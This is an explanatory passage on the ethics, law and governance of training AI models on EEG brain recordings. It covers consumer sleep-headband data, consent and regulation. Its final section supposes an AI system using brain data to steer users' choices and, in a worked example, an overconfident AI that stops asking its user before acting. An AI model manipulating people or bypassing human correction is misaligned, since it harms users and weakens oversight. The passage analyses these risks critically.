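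If the malaria researcher withdrew her consent after training, the developer couldn't simply delete her contribution from the model. Training on her recordings slightly changes a very large number of the model's adjustable values, and those changes are mixed with changes from everyone else's data. The sure way to remove her contribution is to train the model again without her recordings, which may cost far more than the recordings did. Training on a decoded transcript carries a more direct risk, because language models sometimes reproduce their training text word for word. Hanley and colleagues cite work that extracted medical data this way. It is unknown whether anyone could extract a person's EEG from a brain foundation model.

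### Sleep headbands that supplied training data

In November 2026, Science magazine and the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network published a year-long investigation of companies that sell brain-sensing devices. According to Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models*, such companies have collected tens of millions of hours of EEG, and several use it to train brain foundation models without making this clear in their privacy policies.

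The best-documented case is Interaxon, the Canadian maker of the Muse headband for sleep and meditation. It trained a model on about 50,000 hours of customers' recordings after removing names and email addresses, but its privacy policy did not explicitly tell users about AI training. When *Science* asked, the chief marketing officer, Nadia Kumentas, said, "We agree users should be explicitly informed." The company then changed the policy to say that it trains machine-learning models on de-identified data. But it had already trained the model, and Bradbury (2026), in *Muse sleep band users weren’t told their brain data was training AI*, points out that removing those users' influence from it would be extremely difficult.

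Emotiv trained its "Large Brain Model" on recordings from users of its high-end devices. DQ 地球圖輯隊's *同意看睡眠報告不等於授權腦波* ("Agreeing to a sleep report is not authorising use of your brainwaves", 2026, in Chinese) says that Emotiv now trains on de-identified recordings only if users opt in. The report also says that the start-up Piramidal, working with the Cleveland Clinic, used more than four million hours of EEG to build a similar model, which caught 90% of seizures in early tests.

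Science also reviewed 57 companies that collect brain data. Only six explicitly promised not to sell it, and more than two-thirds would let it pass to a new owner if another company bought them. Eleven had privacy policies that covered only website visitors, and four had none, so about a quarter had published no policy on the recordings. An earlier review, *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024), found that 29 of 30 consumer companies appeared to have access to users' brain data without meaningful limits.

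These companies recorded sleeping customers rather than experts choosing between research projects, and they used the recordings to model brain signals rather than to teach a language model to reason. But Interaxon used five times as many hours as Conduit says it has collected, for a purpose its customers hadn't heard about. A company with recordings of experts at work could also use them for something the experts hadn't heard about.

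### Proposals for governing the data

Hanley and colleagues discuss training AI systems on brain data as one of four likely uses of brain foundation models, and warn that it will increase the pressure to collect recordings outside hospitals and laboratories. They leave the hardest questions open but propose safeguards that developers could adopt now:

- Before recording anyone, say explicitly that the data may train general-purpose models, including commercial and non-medical ones. A phrase such as "future research" isn't enough.
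- Check what people in older datasets agreed to. If they didn't agree to this kind of training, leave the data out unless there is new authorisation or a robust justification.
- When combining datasets, follow the strictest terms that apply to any of them.
- Test whether the data would let someone identify participants or extract their recordings from the model. When the risks are unclear, give outsiders controlled access instead of releasing everything.
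- Document who is in the data and who is missing, and test the model on different groups. One set of EEG classifiers for Parkinson's disease was 81% accurate for men and 64% for women.

Suppose a developer mixed new recordings of experts with a hospital archive restricted to medical research. Under the rule that the strictest terms apply to the whole mixture, the developer couldn't use it to train a commercial assistant.

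They are also wary of paying individuals for brain data, because payment treats a person's body and health history as something to sell and puts the most pressure on people who need the money. They would prefer to return benefits to the communities and institutions that supplied the data, for instance through cheaper access, and to have organisations such as data trusts look after the recordings. This approach suits public archives better than it suits the malaria researcher, who is doing skilled work for the developer. It would be strange to pay her for a written plan but not for a recorded one. Their concern about payment applies more strongly to someone who earns $15 an hour labelling data and could earn double by wearing a headset.

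The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, argues in its statement *Governing neuro-AI* (Ethics Advice Mechanism, September 2026) that protecting individuals' data isn't enough. It wants policy to cover whole "neuro-AI infrastructures", which include devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services and business practices, because these systems may infer a person's mental state, adapt to it and influence it in a continuous loop. The group acknowledges that many of these abilities are still unevenly developed, and asks for rules in proportion to both present and plausible future abilities.

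The statement defines these infrastructures by the neurotechnology applications they produce. A headset that collects reasoning traces would fit that definition, but a chatbot trained on the traces might not, since its users don't wear a device. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) favours laws based on use, mainly to protect basic research. Under that approach, lawmakers could write specific rules for using neurodata to train general AI models.

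### What the law covers

Nobody wrote the main existing rules with this proposal in mind.

| Measure | Binding? | Does it cover training a general AI model on brain recordings? |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation on neurotechnology | No | Its consent principles apply to the recording, but it can't compel a developer |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Yes | Yes, if someone could identify the person |
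| EU AI Act | Yes | Partly, through disclosure of training content |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | Yes | Only if the developer is deceptive or unfair |
| US health privacy law (HIPAA) | Yes | Usually not, once the data leave the health system or lose their identifiers |
| California and Colorado privacy laws | Yes | Partly, and differently in each state |
| MIND Act, a US Senate bill | Not law | It would order a review of how to protect the data |

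UNESCO's member states adopted the recommendation in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity. The UN Secretary-General has since asked governments to give neural data the highest level of legal protection, with clear limits on its sale and reuse. Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) notes that his report doesn't bind governments either, and warns that state authorities could obtain recordings from consumer devices or use them as evidence. They could do the same with a developer's store of reasoning traces.

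The GDPR doesn't mention brain data, but it applies to any information about an identifiable person, and training a model on that information counts as processing it. If a recording reveals something about the person's health, the developer generally needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground. The malaria researcher could withdraw her consent and ask the developer to delete the recording. Whether the trained model also contains her personal data depends on how easily someone could extract it, so her rights over the model may be much less certain than her rights over the recording.

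Hanley and colleagues criticise the AI Act for regulating mainly how people use a system rather than how developers train it. They are broadly right, though the Act does require providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A developer would probably have to disclose that it had used brain recordings, but not to show that the people recorded had agreed.

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, explains that the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but has to judge them case by case and can't directly regulate medical devices. It might pursue a company that didn't tell customers it was using their data to train AI, but would have a weaker case if the contract plainly described the training.

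At least four US states protect neural data. California's law covers employees as well as customers, and lets them limit some uses of sensitive information. Colorado's law excludes people acting as employees, and protects neural data only when a company uses or intends to use it for identification. The malaria researcher could therefore have rights in California that she would lack in Colorado. Hanley and colleagues add that it's often unclear whether such laws protect only the raw signal or also what a company infers from it. A decoded sentence such as "the pilot looks lucky" might count as an inference.

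Chile added protection for brain activity to its constitution in 2021. Open Forum's *Your brain for sale* describes a 2023 case in which Senator Guido Girardi sued Emotiv over its Insight headset, and the Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data. Deletion worked for a stored file, but it wouldn't have removed the data from a model already trained on it.

### Recording people at work

A freelance expert who turns down a recording session loses only the fee, but an employee who refuses may worry about her job. For this reason, European regulators generally don't treat an employee's consent as freely given, so an employer there would need another legal ground, which may be hard to find for AI training. The AI Act also bans most systems that infer employees' emotions at work. The ban might cover a decoder that detects frustration, but probably not one that only detects faulty steps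 in an argument.

Most private employees in the United States have no general right to refuse monitoring. Federal disability law restricts medical examinations at work, and a court might count an EEG recording as one, but the question is unsettled. Some employers in other countries already require brain sensors. According to an essay in Scientific American, train drivers on the Beijing–Shanghai line wear them throughout the working day. To make participation voluntary, a developer could recruit employees through someone other than their managers, pay the same for unrecorded work, and not tell the employer who declined.

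Ownership is just as unsettled. Copyright protects expressive works, so it wouldn't cover a file of voltages. The closest American precedent is *Moore v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1990 case about a patient whose doctors developed a profitable cell line from his removed spleen. California's Supreme Court held that he didn't own the cells, but allowed him to sue because his doctor hadn't told him about the commercial interest. If courts treated brain recordings the same way, the malaria researcher would have a stronger claim for what the developer failed to tell her than for ownership of the recording. In practice, her contract would probably decide who owns what, and it would need separate terms for the raw recording, the decoded text and any model trained on them.

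The contract can't settle everything, because some of what she thinks about isn't hers to give away. Her pilot result is unpublished and may belong to her employer. She may be reviewing a rival's manuscript that week. The failed field study involved villagers and colleagues who never agreed to take part in AI training. She would leave such things out of a written report, but she can't easily avoid thinking about them. And if her employer allowed recordings of its plans to be shared outside the organization, it might later find it harder to claim that it had protected those plans as trade secrets.

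The invented folder of evidence about three projects would avoid much of this, because it contains nothing confidential. But the researcher would still compare it with what she remembers, and her memory of the rainy season, the most useful part of her reasoning, comes from somebody's confidential project. She could help a developer cut the confidential passages from a spoken trace, but neither of them would know which parts of a brain recording to cut.

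### Would it make AI safer?

Supporters hope that a model trained on how people think will be easier to align, because it would share human concepts and not just produce human-sounding text. A commenter on the 2021 post about BCIs and alignment added that people struggle to rate an answer on fifteen scales at once, such as how funny, gross or exciting it is, but a recording might contain all of those reactions.

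The experiments so far don't test this hope, and nobody has shown that a model trained on brain data lies less or accepts correction more readily. Reasoning like a human also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since people who deceive others reason that way too.

Critics worry that the same data would make models more capable, which is largely what Donoso wants. If recordings of the malaria researcher taught a model when to persist with a difficult idea, the model would be better at all long projects, including harmful ones. Nobody has measured whether recordings improve a model's conduct or its abilities on open-ended work.

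The other worry is manipulation. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) warn that a system connected to someone's brain could steer her choices for a third party's benefit before she noticed. They want developers to owe users the same duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that a doctor or lawyer owes, and to build those duties into the system with a separate "guardian" model. They also stress that current devices can't read arbitrary thoughts. Sternstein (2026) reports in *AI-powered military neurotech* that scientists have similar concerns about monitoring soldiers' mental states.

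Their scenario requires the user to wear a device, but training on recordings could create a similar problem without one. Donoso's method for penalising doubtful steps needs a model that predicts when a reader will feel doubt. A developer could use that predictor to find weak arguments, but an advertiser or a propagandist could use it to test a thousand versions of a false claim and publish the one that raised the least doubt. Developers would therefore have to control access to the predictor as well as to the recordings.

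In another exchange under the 2021 post, a commenter questioned whether more data about people always helps. The commenter thought brain data might lead an AI system away from the way people understand themselves. The system might explain the malaria researcher's behaviour in terms of neurons instead of beliefs and wishes, or conclude that she wants praise when she says she wants to help patients. Asked to clarify, the commenter cited cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences while still learning what they are. Such a machine has a reason to accept correction while it is unsure of those preferences, but loses that reason once it can predict the person accurately.

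Suppose, for example, a machine estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of gaining her 10 points and a 40% chance of losing her 10. It can act at once or ask her first, in which case she will veto the plan if it is bad. Asking takes up time she values at half a point.

| Machine's confidence in the plan | Expected value of acting | Expected value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 |

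If the AI is 60% confident that the plan suits her, it should ask before acting. If brain data raise its confidence to 99%, it should act without asking, and she is better off if the 99% is accurate. But if the decoder has made the AI overconfident and the plan still has only a 60% chance of suiting her, it will act anyway and earn 2 points on average instead of the 5.5 it would earn by asking. The commenter concluded that researchers need methods of learning human values that come with a principled argument that more data will lead to better results, not that people should withhold the data.
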